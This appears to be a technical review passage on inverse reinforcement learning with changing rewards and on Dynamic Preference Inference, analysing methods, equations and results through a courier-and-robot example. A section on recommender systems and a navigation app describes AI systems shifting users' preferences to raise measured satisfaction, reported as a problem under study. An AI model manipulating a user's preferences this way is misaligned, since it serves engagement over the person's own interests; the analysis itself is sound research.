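Suppose the courier has two modes, hurried (w = 0.8) and balanced (w = 0.5), with a 5 per cent chance of switching each night. The dispatcher knows the courier was hurried on Sunday, then sees the courier take B on each of the next four mornings. The table gives the dispatcher's belief that the courier was in the balanced mode, with β = 1.

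| Morning | Belief that morning | Belief after all four trips |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 14% | 58% |
| Tuesday | 38% | 78% |
| Wednesday | 66% | 84% |
| Thursday | 85% | 85% |

The middle column comes from a forward pass, which carries the belief from one morning to the next, allows for an overnight switch, and applies Bayes' rule to each new trip. A backward pass then revises the earlier beliefs using later trips. On Monday the switch looked like a lapse, but the trips through Thursday suggest that it probably happened before Monday's trip. A robot that had to act on Monday could not have used those later trips.

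Hierarchical inverse Q-learning also has to learn the modes and switching probabilities, so it uses expectation-maximization. The forward and backward passes give the probability of each mode at each step. The method then sets the chance of switching from mode i to mode j to the expected number of such switches divided by the expected time spent in mode i. It also solves a separate IRL problem for each mode, using steps sampled according to their probability of belonging to that mode. It repeats the whole procedure until the estimates settle.

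Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step function describes animals' changes of goal better than a smooth curve. Their method predicted held-out moves better than Dynamic IRL, both on a simulated grid and in the labyrinth. But the simulated agent was programmed to switch goals abruptly. On the grid, their method also predicted better when both methods were limited to one unchanging reward function, so part of its advantage comes from solving the IRL problem better. The labyrinth comparison is more persuasive, because extra modes helped their method much more than extra maps helped Dynamic IRL. However, their method's Markov chain allows the switch to come at a different moment in each trip, and Dynamic IRL does not, so the result doesn't show that abruptness alone explains the advantage.

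The number of modes is another assumption, and a designer can either fix it or use a prior that allows new modes to appear. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, describe an earlier method that uses a Chinese restaurant process. Each decision joins an existing goal with probability proportional to the number of decisions already there, or starts a new goal with probability proportional to a constant α. If 15 of the courier's trips belong to one goal and 5 to another, and α = 1, the next trip has a 71 per cent chance of joining the first goal, a 24 per cent chance of joining the second, and a 5 per cent chance of starting a third.

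This prior ignores order, so yesterday's goal counts for no more than last month's. According to Zhu and colleagues, models of this kind tend to create redundant modes and switch rapidly between them. A "sticky" prior adds extra probability to staying in the same mode, but makes inference require a lot of computation. Šošić and colleagues use a prior that links decisions close together in time or space, without estimating a table of switching probabilities.

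### Switches that depend on place and history

In a plain Markov chain, a mouse is as likely to lose interest in water at the far end of the maze as just after a drink. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction with SWIRL, a model in which the probability of the next mode, P(z′|z, s), depends on the animal's state s as well as its present mode z. The reward within a mode can also depend on the last L states. The paper fits SWIRL with the same forward and backward passes, followed by gradient updates to the rewards and switching probabilities.

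The added history helps to distinguish a change of situation from a change of preference. A mouse that has just drunk can get nothing more from the port for 90 seconds, so it leaves. A model that uses only the present location has to treat the departure as a change of goal or a weaker liking for the port. With two locations of history, the same goal can account for both arriving and leaving. SWIRL found that in its "explore" mode a mouse valued reaching the port at 0.7, staying there at 0.4 and leaving it at 1.0, on a scale from 0 to 1.

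Ke and colleagues tested four versions of the model on a simulated grid where water was available once per visit. Only the version with both state-dependent switching and two-step history recovered the rewards accurately. In the labyrinth, they divided the records of the ten thirsty mice into 238 trajectories of 500 steps, without selecting similar trips. The full version again predicted best and found three modes: water, home and explore. Extending the history to three and four steps improved prediction further but hardly changed the inferred modes.

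Including history made predictions worse on a third dataset, of mice wandering in an empty arena. Ke and colleagues take this as a sign that the mice's behaviour depends only on the present state. They also note that they merged repeated actions when preparing the data, which made the time between steps uneven and may have hidden any dependence on history.

State-dependent switching doesn't fully resolve the ambiguity. If the courier slows down whenever it rains, the slowdown could come from a preference that switches with the weather, or from a fixed preference and a road that rain makes worse. Models based on either explanation can predict the same trips. The dispatcher can choose between them only if her scores for each route take rain into account.

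### PRISM: a network in place of a switching rule

SWIRL represents history by treating each sequence of recent states as a single state. With 127 nodes and two steps, that makes 16,129 states, and each further step multiplies the number by 127. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the switching rule with a small recurrent neural network, which processes a trajectory step by step and keeps a running summary of it. The method, PRISM, can therefore learn how much of the past matters.

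At step i the network outputs a weight f(φᵢ)ₖ for each mode k, where φᵢ is what the network observes. PRISM combines this with how well each mode explains the action:

P(zᵢ = k) = f(φᵢ)ₖ πₖ(aᵢ|sᵢ) / Σⱼ f(φᵢ)ⱼ πⱼ(aᵢ|sᵢ).

This is Bayes' rule with the network's output as the prior. Suppose the network gives 0.7 to the hurried mode and 0.3 to the balanced one, and the courier takes B. Multiplying each prior by that mode's probability of choosing B gives 0.7 × 0.231 = 0.162 for the hurried mode and 0.3 × 0.691 = 0.207 for the balanced one, so the balanced mode gets 56 per cent of the responsibility for the trip.

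Given the network's outputs, the modes at different steps are independent, so no backward pass is needed. Computation for n steps and K modes grows as nK, compared with nK² for a Markov chain, which is a modest reduction with three modes.

Sheng and colleagues prove that each round of training splits exactly into separate problems. The log-probability of a mode and an action together is the sum of two logarithms, so the objective is

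Σᵢ Σₖ ρᵢₖ log f(φᵢ)ₖ + Σᵢ Σₖ ρᵢₖ log πₖ(aᵢ|sᵢ),

where ρᵢₖ is the responsibility of mode k for step i, calculated from the previous round's estimates. The first sum involves only the network. The second falls into K parts, each involving one reward function, and each part is an ordinary IRL problem in which a step counts in proportion to its responsibility. A closed-form method solves these if the environment's transition probabilities are known. No variational approximation is involved, but repeated rounds can still settle on a solution that is not the best overall. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning has a similar decomposition, with a Markov chain where PRISM has the network.

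This objective lets the network's output change freely at every step, so PRISM can add two penalties: the absolute change in output between steps, weighted by responsibility, and the KL divergence from the previous output to the new one. Suppose the output for the hurried mode falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The absolute changes add up to 0.8 whether this happens in one jump or four equal steps, so the first penalty discourages flickering but penalises a sharp switch no more than a gradual one. The second penalty is 1.76 for the jump and totals 0.44 over the four steps, so it favours gradual change.

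The first test used 1,024 simulated trajectories on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts out heading for a goal but may give up and return to the start. A hidden counter c rises by one at each barrier, and the probability that the agent gives up is min{0.15c, 0.9}, which rises from 15 per cent after one barrier to 90 per cent from the sixth onwards. The counter represents growing frustration, which a Markov chain over modes cannot represent. The table gives the error in the recovered behaviour's value under the true rewards.

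| Method | Heading for the goal | Giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| The same kind of IRL with one fixed reward | 2.06 | 6.74 |

PRISM also had the highest held-out log-likelihood, with hierarchical inverse Q-learning close behind. Sheng and colleagues state that PRISM had the lowest error in both modes, but in their own figures the method with one fixed reward had the lowest error for the goal. PRISM's lead over hierarchical inverse Q-learning is about the size of the reported uncertainties. The comparison left out SWIRL, the competing method that also uses history.

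In the labyrinth, with the same ten mice, 127 nodes and 238 trajectories, PRISM reached a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are natural logarithms per step, PRISM typically assigned a probability of 52 per cent to the mouse's actual move, compared with 48 per cent for SWIRL. Both methods found the same three modes.

This comparison may be unfair because, in the grid and labyrinth tests, the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step. If one mode turns left 90 per cent of the time and another turns right 90 per cent of the time, the network can use the turn it received as input to select the matching mode. It then appears to predict the turn with 90 per cent confidence, even if the mouse chose at random. SWIRL lacks this advantage because its switching probabilities depend only on the previous mode and state. The smoothness penalties,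 which Sheng and colleagues used only in the labyrinth, limit this effect but don't remove it.

The fit also kept improving with more modes, from −0.65 with three to −0.52 with six. Sheng and colleagues chose three because the task has only two explicit goals, water and home, they saw the gains level off from four modes, and SWIRL's main results also use three. They also applied PRISM to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control and got four modes: approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling. An operator who reaches for a cup, grips it and carries it may want the same thing throughout, so the mode can change without the preference changing.

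PRISM works offline, with every state and action available before inference begins. Sheng and colleagues also tried a variant with explicit switching probabilities, which could follow behaviour as it happens. It predicted about as well as PRISM but gave less interpretable rewards. PRISM, SWIRL and hierarchical inverse Q-learning all recover a separate reward function for each mode, and none of them infers weights over objectives listed in advance. Dynamic Preference Inference does work with listed objectives and re-estimates their weights from recent experience, but the agent uses it to estimate its own weights rather than another agent's.

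### As few switches as possible

Shehab and colleagues do not assume when or how often the reward changes. They look for the reward sequence that explains the behaviour with the fewest switches.

With known routes and a courier who never lapses, the dispatcher can do this by hand. On Monday the courier takes B, so w is between 0.36 and 0.67. On Tuesday B is closed and the courier takes A, so w is at least 0.5. On Wednesday every route is open and the courier takes C, so w is at most 0.36. On Thursday B is closed and the courier takes C, so w is at most 0.5. Working backwards, any weight up to 0.36 explains Thursday and Wednesday but not Tuesday, so there must be a switch between Tuesday and Wednesday. Any weight from 0.5 to 0.67 explains both Tuesday and Monday, so one switch is enough.

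The published algorithm applies the same idea to whole reward functions. It starts at the last step and extends a stretch backwards for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy. It checks this by solving linear equations, and uses bisection to find how far back each stretch goes before starting the next. Shehab and colleagues prove that this greedy method finds the minimum number of switches in polynomial time. The method works because a reward that explains a long stretch also explains every part of it, so ending a stretch early can't save a switch later.

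The method needs the policy at every state and step, and has to estimate it from repeated trajectories that all switch at the same times. This takes far more data than anyone could collect by watching one courier. On a five-by-five grid with 50 steps and five true switches, the method found all five from 8 million trajectories, an average of 3.5 from 1 million, and 1.1 from 200,000. When data are scarce, it tends to find too few switches, because it allows for error in the estimated policy and a history with fewer switches then fits.

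A second version assumes that all the rewards are combinations of the same few unknown features. It makes the reward at each step a column of a matrix and searches for a low-rank matrix, using a standard convex approximation. Its rewards generalized better to grids with new obstacles than those from Dynamic IRL. If the features are known, only their weights have to be inferred, which is the case closest to preference inference.

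The methods also differ in whether they assume an agent foresees changes in its own rewards. This model assumes the agent plans with full knowledge of its future rewards, while Dynamic IRL, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, SWIRL and PRISM assume it plans as if its present reward will last forever. A courier who goes slowly in the morning to save energy for an afternoon rush fits the first assumption, but the other four methods may infer from the slow trip that the courier puts a low weight on speed.

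### Demonstrators who are still learning

A person's behaviour can change because they learn something, even if their preferences stay fixed. Suppose a new courier with w = 0.8 believes that A is always jammed and takes B for a month. The courier then tries A, finds it clear and takes it from then on. Fitting a switching model to these choices will show the weight on speed rising above 2/3, although only the courier's beliefs changed.

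This reading is plausible for one case in Zhu and colleagues' data. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the experimenters moved the water to the other spout once a mouse was choosing well. The method found three modes, labelled exploitation, disengagement and exploration, in which the mice chose correctly on 86, 64 and 56 per cent of trials respectively. Exploration appeared mainly just after the water had moved. The mice probably wanted water the whole time and were working out where it was. Ashwood and colleagues avoided this problem in the labyrinth because they selected similar trips, which excluded roughly the first 25 from each mouse.

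Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, measured how much worse an observer infers preferences when it ignores the demonstrator's learning. Their simulated demonstrators learned to cross a small grid by trial and error, and the observer began with 25 candidate rewards, each with a probability of 4 per cent. After 181 trajectories, an observer that assumed a fixed policy gave the true reward a probability barely above 4 per cent. The early trajectories misled the observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

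An observer who models the learning can do much better. For each candidate reward, Giles and Chan's algorithm simulates what a learner with that reward would have concluded from the trajectories so far, and uses this to predict the next trajectory. The assumed learning rule need not be exactly right. For one type of learner, the algorithm gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent under a wide range of wrong settings.

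A learner can reveal more than an expert. Suppose a machine has two buttons, one that usually gives an apple and one that usually gives a banana. The more random the machine, the less an expert's choice reveals, and if both buttons give either fruit half the time, it reveals nothing. A learner who presses a button, gets a banana and then tries the other button gives some evidence of preferring apples, however random the machine is. Giles and Chan also built four rewards that differed only by potential shaping, so a fixed Boltzmann-rational policy could not distinguish them. An observer watching a fairly consistent learner eventually became certain which reward was the true one.

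Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, use the changes in the policy directly. They assume an artificial agent that updates its policy parameters θ by

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α γᵗ R ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ, θₜ),

where α is the learning rate. An observer who knew α and the parameters before and after an update could solve for the reward R. The parameters are hidden, so the method estimates a policy from each bundle of B consecutive trajectories. A large bundle reduces sampling noise but mixes policies that differ, and the paper's error bound has one term that shrinks with B and two that grow. The dispatcher faces the same trade-off when she decides how many weeks of trips to use. Sivakumar and colleagues also require a known and small learning rate, which nobody has for a human learner.

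### When the observer changes the preferences

The observers discussed so far only watch the agent. A recommender system also decides what its users see, which can change what they like. An AI assistant could likewise influence how its user's tastes drift over months. Tracking the weights more accurately doesn't solve this problem, because a system can correctly infer a preference that it created.

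*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) measures the effect with simulated users. One recommender only maximizes engagement, while another is also penalized for shifting preferences in suspect ways. The table shows how each system's recommendations score under three versions of the user's preferences when the recommenders are trained with access to the users' true dynamics.

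| Preferences used for scoring | Engagement only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user has under this recommender | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the user started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those the user would have under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The engagement-only system looks better when judged only by the users it has shaped. By their original preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The penalty targets the other two measures, so their improvement is expected. It is more useful to know that the penalty lowered the first measure by only about 2.2 points. To apply the penalty, a designer has to predict how preferences would have developed under different recommendations, which is harder than inferring current preferences. Training in a simulator gave similar results.

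*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines which preferences a system should serve if its own actions can change them. It extends the usual decision model to let a person's reward function change over time, so the same event can be good under one version of the function and bad under another. It compares eight notions of alignment and finds that each is either too risk-averse to be practical or may permit undesirable influence.

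This dilemma can arise with the courier's routes. Suppose the courier starts at w = 0.5, and the dispatcher's navigation app can raise this to 0.8 by recommending A for a month. At 0.5, A is worth 5.0 to the courier and B is worth 6.5. At 0.8, A is worth 8.0 and B is worth 6.8. Compared with recommending B and leaving the weight at 0.5, the app loses 1.5 points on each trip until the weight changes and gains 1.5 on each trip after that. If the app maximizes satisfaction as measured by the courier's current weight on each trip, it should therefore change the weight of any courier who will stay for more than two months. Even this calculation assumes that a point means the same to the courier before and after the change.

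Serving the original weight removes that incentive, but it also holds the courier to that weight even if they would have come to prefer A without the app, perhaps by becoming a more skilful rider. The app could instead aim for the weight the courier would have reached without it. It would then have to estimate that weight, and the remaining influences on the courier, such as advertising or pressure from a manager, may be no better than the app's own. A stricter rule would allow a departure from B only if both versions of the courier approved. That rule would prevent the manipulation, but it would also stop the app from recommending A to a courier who had changed for good reasons.

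## Dynamic Preference Inference: an agent that infers its own current weights

The delivery robot has no demonstrator to watch, so it must infer its own weights and revise them when conditions change. Dynamic Preference Inference (DPI), which Cao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, trains two networks to do this. An appraisal network turns the agent's recent states into a belief about the weights, and a preference-conditioned policy acts on weights drawn from that belief.

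The two main test tasks have five objectives each. In Queue, an agent waiting for food can stay in line or cut ahead, and it receives separate rewards for progress, time, fairness, energy and meeting a deadline. In Maze, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and the objectives are the same except that hazards replace fairness. Sudden events change the conditions partway through an episode. For example, service in the queue may slow down, or a new patch of hazards may appear in the maze. The agent can detect these events only through the state.

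### From three states to a set of weights

The appraisal network reads the H most recent states, and H is 3 in both tasks. In the maze each state is an image that also encodes the remaining time and energy. Convolutional layers summarize each image, and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a kind of recurrent network, combines the three results. Two small networks then output the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian over a latent vector z, which has one entry per objective. A softmax turns z into weights:

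q(z | sₜ₋₂, sₜ₋₁, sₜ) = N(μ, σ²), with ω = softmax(z).

The agent needs more than one state because some events change a rate. In an energy drought, for example, each step in the maze uses twice as much energy. The agent can detect this by comparing the energy left in successive states, but hardly from a single state. When Cao and colleagues cut H to 1, the average return per episode dropped significantly. Performance levelled off only at about nine states, so their choice of three sacrifices some performance to save computation.

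### Choosing among eight candidates

At every step the agent draws K = 8 latent vectors from the Gaussian and converts each one into a weight vector. A critic network, V(s, ω), predicts the return vector the agent would collect from state s if it behaved according to ω. The agent keeps the candidate with the highest predicted weighted return,

ω̂ = the ωᵢ that maximizes ωᵢ · V(s, ωᵢ),

and samples its action from the policy π(a | s, ω̂).

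The policy and critic learn by comparing predictions with results, one objective at a time. The error at each step is also a vector:

δ = r + γV(s′, ω̂) − V(s, ω̂).

Suppose the robot expected (7, 6) for speed and safety. It earns (1, 0) on this stretch of road and now expects (7, 5) from the rest of the trip. With γ = 0.99, δ is (0.93, −1.05), so the step was faster and less safe than predicted. If the weights are 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for safety, the weighted error is 0.53, and training makes the action more likely. With the weights swapped, the error is −0.65, and training makes the action less likely.

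The full method adds up the discounted errors from later steps, then takes the weighted sum. It updates the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20 per cent in one update. The critic's loss is the average of the squared error in the return vector and the squared error in that vector's weighted sum. Training an agent on the maze took 150,000 steps, or about 15 minutes on one graphics card.

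### How the appraisal network learns

The appraisal network needs a training signal of its own, since nobody supplies correct weights. Cao and colleagues stipulate that recent experience e supports a latent vector z according to

p(e | z) ∝ exp(β ω · G),

where G is the return vector that the actor and critic estimate for that experience. With a standard Gaussian prior, N(0, I), the evidence lower bound becomes

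ELBO = β E[ω · G] − KL(q(z | e) ‖ N(0, I)).

The returns are evidence only during training, when the network learns to predict weights from three states so that they suit the returns the agent later collects. After training, the network computes its belief from the states alone, and the agent uses the critic's predictions to choose among the eight candidates.

The text sets β to 1, but the training settings also include a KL weight of 0.1, which does not appear in the printed objective. If the code multiplies the KL term by 0.1, the effect on the belief is the same as setting β to 10.

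Maximizing ω · G alone could make the weights oscillate or chase temporary fluctuations, so Cao and colleagues add two more losses. The alignment loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the network's predicted weights and the return vector:

L_dir = 1 − (ω_pred · G) / (‖ω_pred‖ ‖G‖).

The self-consistency loss, L_stab = ‖ω_pred − ω̂‖², pulls the prediction towards the candidate that the agent selected. The appraisal network minimizes

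−ELBO + λL_dir + ηL_stab, with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.01.

This report uses η where the paper uses γ, because γ is the discount factor here. The paper's algorithm listing multiplies the cosine by λ a second time, so the effective strength of the alignment loss may be 0.01.

### Removing and rescaling the parts

Cao and colleagues found that removing any one of the KL term, the alignment loss or the self-consistency loss lowered the average reward over the first eight steps after an event. They also replaced the actor–critic with Q-learning, and separately halved and doubled the strength of each added loss. The table gives the share of Queue episodes that succeeded.

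| Version of DPI | Success in Queue |
|---|---|
| Default | 39.95% ± 2.75 |
| Self-consistency loss halved | 38.57% ± 2.10 |
| Self-consistency loss doubled | 35.85% ± 1.02 |
| Alignment loss halved | 30.43% ± 3.27 |
| Alignment loss doubled | 36.93% ± 0.46 |
| Q-learning in place of PPO | 29.09% ± 5.33 |

In the maze, replacing PPO with Q-learning reduced the success rate from 59 to 43 per cent. Halving the alignment loss reduced successes almost as much, and the margins around that result and the default do not overlap. This does not fit the paper's description of DPI as fairly robust to these settings, with every result within one standard deviation of the default.

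These ablations all use K = 8. Testing K = 1, where the agent would act on a single draw from its belief, would show how much of DPI's performance comes from the appraisal network and how much from letting the critic choose among candidates.

### Evidence without a comparison

The ablations measure the agent's performance, but what its weights mean depends on the evidence model. DPI keeps the exponential from the Boltzmann formula but drops the comparison with rejected options, so a weight vector gains support from the return it would assign to recent experience, regardless of the agent's alternatives. The calculations that follow apply the published equations to simple cases, and Cao and colleagues do not report them.

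Suppose the robot has just taken route B, which returns (7, 6), and considers the same three weights on speed as the dispatcher did. The dispatcher's formula divides by a sum over all three routes, while DPI's does not. The table shows the resulting beliefs, starting from an even prior over the three weights, with β = 1.

| | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher's formula, under either way of scoring safety | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
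| DPI's formula, safety scored from 0 to 10 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| DPI's formula, safety scored from −10 to 0 | under 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The dispatcher's belief peaks at the weight that makes B a sensible choice. Under DPI's formula, B is worth 6 + w, which rises from 6 at w = 0 to 7 at w = 1. The belief leans towards speed only because of this increase.

The last row subtracts 10 from every route's safety score, which turns safety points into penalties. Route C now returns (0, 0) and B returns (7, −4). For any given weight, this lowers every route's weighted score by the same amount, so no courier would change routes and the dispatcher's belief stays the same. But the robot becomes almost certain that it should hurry.

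An unnormalized likelihood has to be divided by its sum over all the histories that could have occurred, and this division protects the dispatcher. The sum normally depends on the weights, but Cao and colleagues assume in their derivation that it does not, so they can leave it out of the ELBO. Including it would make the inference circular, because the agent's own policy produced the history.

The assumption is therefore understandable, but the resulting method is easier to defend as a rule for choosing weights than as a way to infer them. The rule favors weights under which recent experience scores well, and penalizes departures from equal weights.

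### When a penalty gets worse

With two objectives, the most probable latent vector satisfies

z₁ − z₂ = 2β ω₁ω₂ (G₁ − G₂).

The left side is also the logarithm of ω₁/ω₂, so the equation determines the weights. If β = 1 and G = (3, 1), weights of 0.70 and 0.30 make both sides about 0.84. The table also gives the values for β = 10, in case the KL weight works that way, and the weights that minimize the alignment loss alone.

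| Return vector G | Weights, β = 1 | Weights, β = 10 | Alignment loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.93, 0.07 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| (−3, −1) | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.07, 0.93 | 0, 1 |
| (−6, −1) | 0.18, 0.82 | 0.03, 0.97 | 0, 1 |

If the first objective is avoiding hazards, doubling its penalty from −3 to −6 lowers its weight from 0.30 to 0.18. The alignment loss doesn't correct this. Because weights can't be negative, when every return is negative the cosine is highest with all the weight on the objective with the smallest penalty. When some returns are positive, the cosine is highest with the weight divided among those objectives in proportion to their returns and none on the rest.

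This matters in the maze because progress and the deadline can only produce rewards, while time, hazards and energy can only produce penalties. With any number of objectives, the most probable weights follow the order of the returns, so the weight on hazards can never exceed the weight on progress. More collisions with hazards would lower the weight on hazards further.

Yet Cao and colleagues report that the agent avoids hazards more after a surge, and they illustrate this with an episode. The rule they wrote by hand for a comparison agent, which is told about events, also conflicts with the formula because it raises the weight on hazards in proportion to the hazards' intensity.

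They justify the alignment loss by saying it "discourages caring about objectives that are unattainable at the moment", and they draw on psychological research into how people abandon goals they can no longer reach. This is reasonable for a bonus the agent can no longer get, although a weight on something the agent can't affect, like the courier's weight on parking, makes no difference to its choices anyway. But a bad return on hazards may only mean that the agent has been careless. The return vector does not distinguish harm the agent could have avoided from harm it could not.

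### Why the agent might avoid hazards anyway

The derivation does not treat penalties separately, so any explanation of the reported caution has to come from how the parts interact. One possibility is that a smaller weight multiplies a larger penalty. In the example with β = 1, the agent would give up 1.29 points on the other objective to avoid a hazard penalty of 3, but only 1.34 points to avoid a penalty of 6. With β = 10, the agent becomes slightly less cautious when the penalty doubles, giving up 0.21 points instead of 0.22.

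A better explanation is that the returns depend on the agent's own behaviour. Suppose a careful path returns 3 for progress and 0 for hazards, while a reckless path returns 4 and −6. If an agent with β = 1 takes the careful path, its most probable weight on hazards is 0.25. At that weight the careful path is worth 2.3 and the reckless one 1.5, so the agent stays careful. If it takes the reckless path instead, the weight is 0.12, which makes the reckless path worth 2.8 and the careful one 2.7, so the agent stays reckless.

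Either habit can sustain itself. An agent that learned to avoid hazards early in training would keep its hazard return near zero, so its weight on hazards would stay moderate. When a surge arrived, the agent could see the new hazards in the state and steer around them without any rise in their weight. Tracking the hazard weight across many surges would show whether this happens.

The KL term helps keep the agent careful by pulling its weights towards equal values. Without it, maximizing the weighted return would put all the weight on the objective with the highest return, so an agent making good progress would give hazards no weight. This may be one reason why removing the KL term hurt performance.

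The formula's bias toward positive returns might also explain some of DPI's success, since progress and the deadline are the objectives most closely tied to finishing the task. It can't explain all of it, because an agent in the same study with weights fixed to emphasize task completion rarely reached the goal.

Cao and colleagues also cite the cosine similarity between the agent's weights and its current reward vector as evidence that the weights track the situation. This similarity stays positive in the maze and rises sharply after events, whereas it is near zero or negative for the comparison methods. But the alignment loss trains the network to maximize nearly the same quantity, with returns in place of single-step rewards. On an ordinary step towards the goal, the agent earns 1 point for progress and loses 1 for time and a little for energy, so the similarity is positive whenever the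 weighted reward for progress exceeds the weighted penalties. On a step into a hazard, the similarity would be higher if the agent put less weight on hazards.

### The envelope operator, then and now

The rule for selecting among candidates, according to Cao and colleagues, is exactly the envelope operator of Yang and colleagues, applied while the agent acts. The original operator has a different job. It helps a conditioned network learn, by letting each weight vector borrow good behaviour that the network discovered under another. To improve its estimate for weights ω, the network looks up the return vectors it has learned for many other weights ω′ and keeps

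the Q(s, a, ω′) that maximizes ω · Q(s, a, ω′) over all actions a and weights ω′.

The scoring weights ω stay fixed throughout. Suppose a courier network has found route B while training with w = 0.6 but still recommends A for w = 0.5. A method that uses only its estimates for w = 0.5 might need many more trials to find B. The envelope operator compares all the stored routes at w = 0.5, where A is worth 5.0 and B is worth 6.5, and switches to B immediately.

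Yang and colleagues prove that each full update reduces the largest error in weighted value to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge on the best achievable value for every weight. In Super Mario, their method averaged a weighted return of 321, compared with 163 for a similar method without the envelope, although both varied widely over five runs.

DPI changes the scoring weights along with the behaviour, so it scores each candidate using that candidate's own weights. In the courier's city, the best route scores 8.0 at w = 0.2, 6.5 at w = 0.5 and 8.0 at w = 0.8. The original operator returns route B when given w = 0.5. A robot using DPI's rule to choose among the three weights would never choose 0.5, and so would never take B.

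The same thing happens in general because each route's worth is a straight line in w, and the worth of the best route follows whichever line is highest. That upper edge is convex, so its highest point is always at one end. With more objectives, the highest point is at a corner, where one objective has all the weight. Given an accurate critic, an optimal policy and candidates spread over every possible weight vector, the rule would therefore put all the weight on the objective with the highest attainable return.

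In practice the agent chooses from only eight draws, which lie close together when the belief is narrow. The self-consistency loss then moves the belief towards each chosen draw, and the KL term pulls it back towards equal weights. How far the weights drift depends on the balance between these terms.

The units of the scores also affect the robot's behavior. For the dispatcher, scoring safety out of 5 instead of 10 only rescales the inferred weight. For the robot, the same change cuts the value of the best route at w = 0.2 from 8.0 to 4.0 but leaves it at 8.0 for w = 0.8. This breaks the tie and makes the robot hurry.

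Cao and colleagues compare the selection step to a person who considers several ways of weighing morality against survival and acts on the most promising. The analogy suits their Queue task, where they motivate the method with the example of someone who starts out patient and later rationalizes cutting in line. Cutting incurs a fairness penalty, so an agent that expects to cut also expects a worse return on fairness, and the evidence model then lowers the weight on fairness. This describes rationalization quite well, but an agent that decided how much fairness should count in this way would excuse whatever it was about to do.

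### A prior that forgets

The paper introduces DPI as a belief that the agent carries forward in time. In its model, the weights drift from step to step, and the agent uses its belief from the previous step as the prior for the current one, as the dispatcher did when tracking the courier's changing mode.

The ELBO that trains the network instead uses the prior N(0, I) at every step. This prior is centred on equal weights and does not depend on the agent's previous belief. Without evidence, the weights return to equality even if they were unequal just before, although Cao and colleagues write of "anchoring values unless evidence strongly suggests change".

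Suppose the robot's returns were (3, 1) on the last step, which made the most probable weights 0.70 and 0.30, and are (2, 2) on this step. Equal returns give no reason to prefer either objective, so a prior centred on the previous belief would leave the weights at 0.70 and 0.30. The published prior moves them to 0.50 each. Any continuity between steps comes from the states, because two successive windows share two of their three states, and a fact such as a low battery stays in the state for as long as it is true.

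Forgetting helps under this evidence model because it stops repeated returns from compounding. If the returns were (3, 1) at every step, a prior of the same width centred on the last belief would raise the weight on the first objective from 0.70 to 0.81 on the second step and keep pushing it towards 1. The fixed prior holds the weight at 0.70. It also lets the agent respond quickly to an event, since there is no accumulated belief to slow the change.

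Cao and colleagues say the prior keeps the weights nearly uniform early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate. This is true of the average weights but less so of individual draws. With five objectives, a typical draw from the prior gives one objective nearly half the weight and another about 5 per cent, and the agent picks among eight such draws. Cao and colleagues observed the weights becoming gradually more specialized as the critic improved, without collapsing onto a few objectives early on.

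### Judging weights by an outside goal

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, object that DPI does not clearly define the objectives and priors that guide its preferences. They also report finding no public code, although the DPI paper links to a repository. The objection about definitions is too strong, because the DPI paper writes out the prior and the objective in full. It has more force as a question about purpose, because DPI's appraisal network has no standard apart from the return vector for telling good weights from bad ones. When Yang and colleagues searched for hidden weights, they used a scalar reward from the new task as that standard.

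Liu and colleagues give their agent a goal that is not among its weighted objectives, which is to survive. The agent moves around a three-by-three grid, collecting fruit for achievement and batteries for energy. They first train a preference-conditioned controller and freeze it. Another network then learns to map the current state directly to weights, and earns one point for every step the agent survives. If a low weight on energy leads to an empty battery, the points stop and the network learns to avoid that weight in similar states. The network's reward doesn't depend directly on the size or sign of the energy score, although both still affect how the controller behaves at a given weight.

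In a version with danger zones and a third objective, safety, the weights were closest to pure energy in 38 per cent of the states the agent visited and closest to pure safety in 25 per cent. In one episode, the agent initially gave safety almost all the weight, then shifted towards energy as its supply ran low. A growing threat can therefore raise an objective's weight, which DPI's evidence model does not allow when the threat appears as a worsening penalty. But the designer has to decide what ultimate purpose the agent's weights should serve.

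## Setting weights by rules, signals or a learned map

Other agents get more help than DPI does when they change their weights. The table lists six sources of weights, starting with those that rely most on advance instructions.

| Source of the weights | What the agent receives as it runs | What the designer must settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Event schedule | A flag for each event | The possible events and the weights for each |
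| Feedback rule | A measured cost or shortfall | The acceptable limit and the speed of correction |
| Weights from outside | The weights themselves | The range of weights to train on |
| Search on a score | One number that reflects the hidden weights | The objectives |
| Unreliable signal | Weights and a cost limit that may be noisy or late | How far to trust the signal |
| Learned map | The state | The purpose that the weights should serve |

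### A weight vector for each event

An event schedule is a lookup table. The delivery robot's designer might set the weight on speed to 0.5 on ordinary days, 0.8 when a deadline is moved earlier and 0.2 when the road is icy. When a flag signals an event, the robot looks up the new weight and uses it from the next step.

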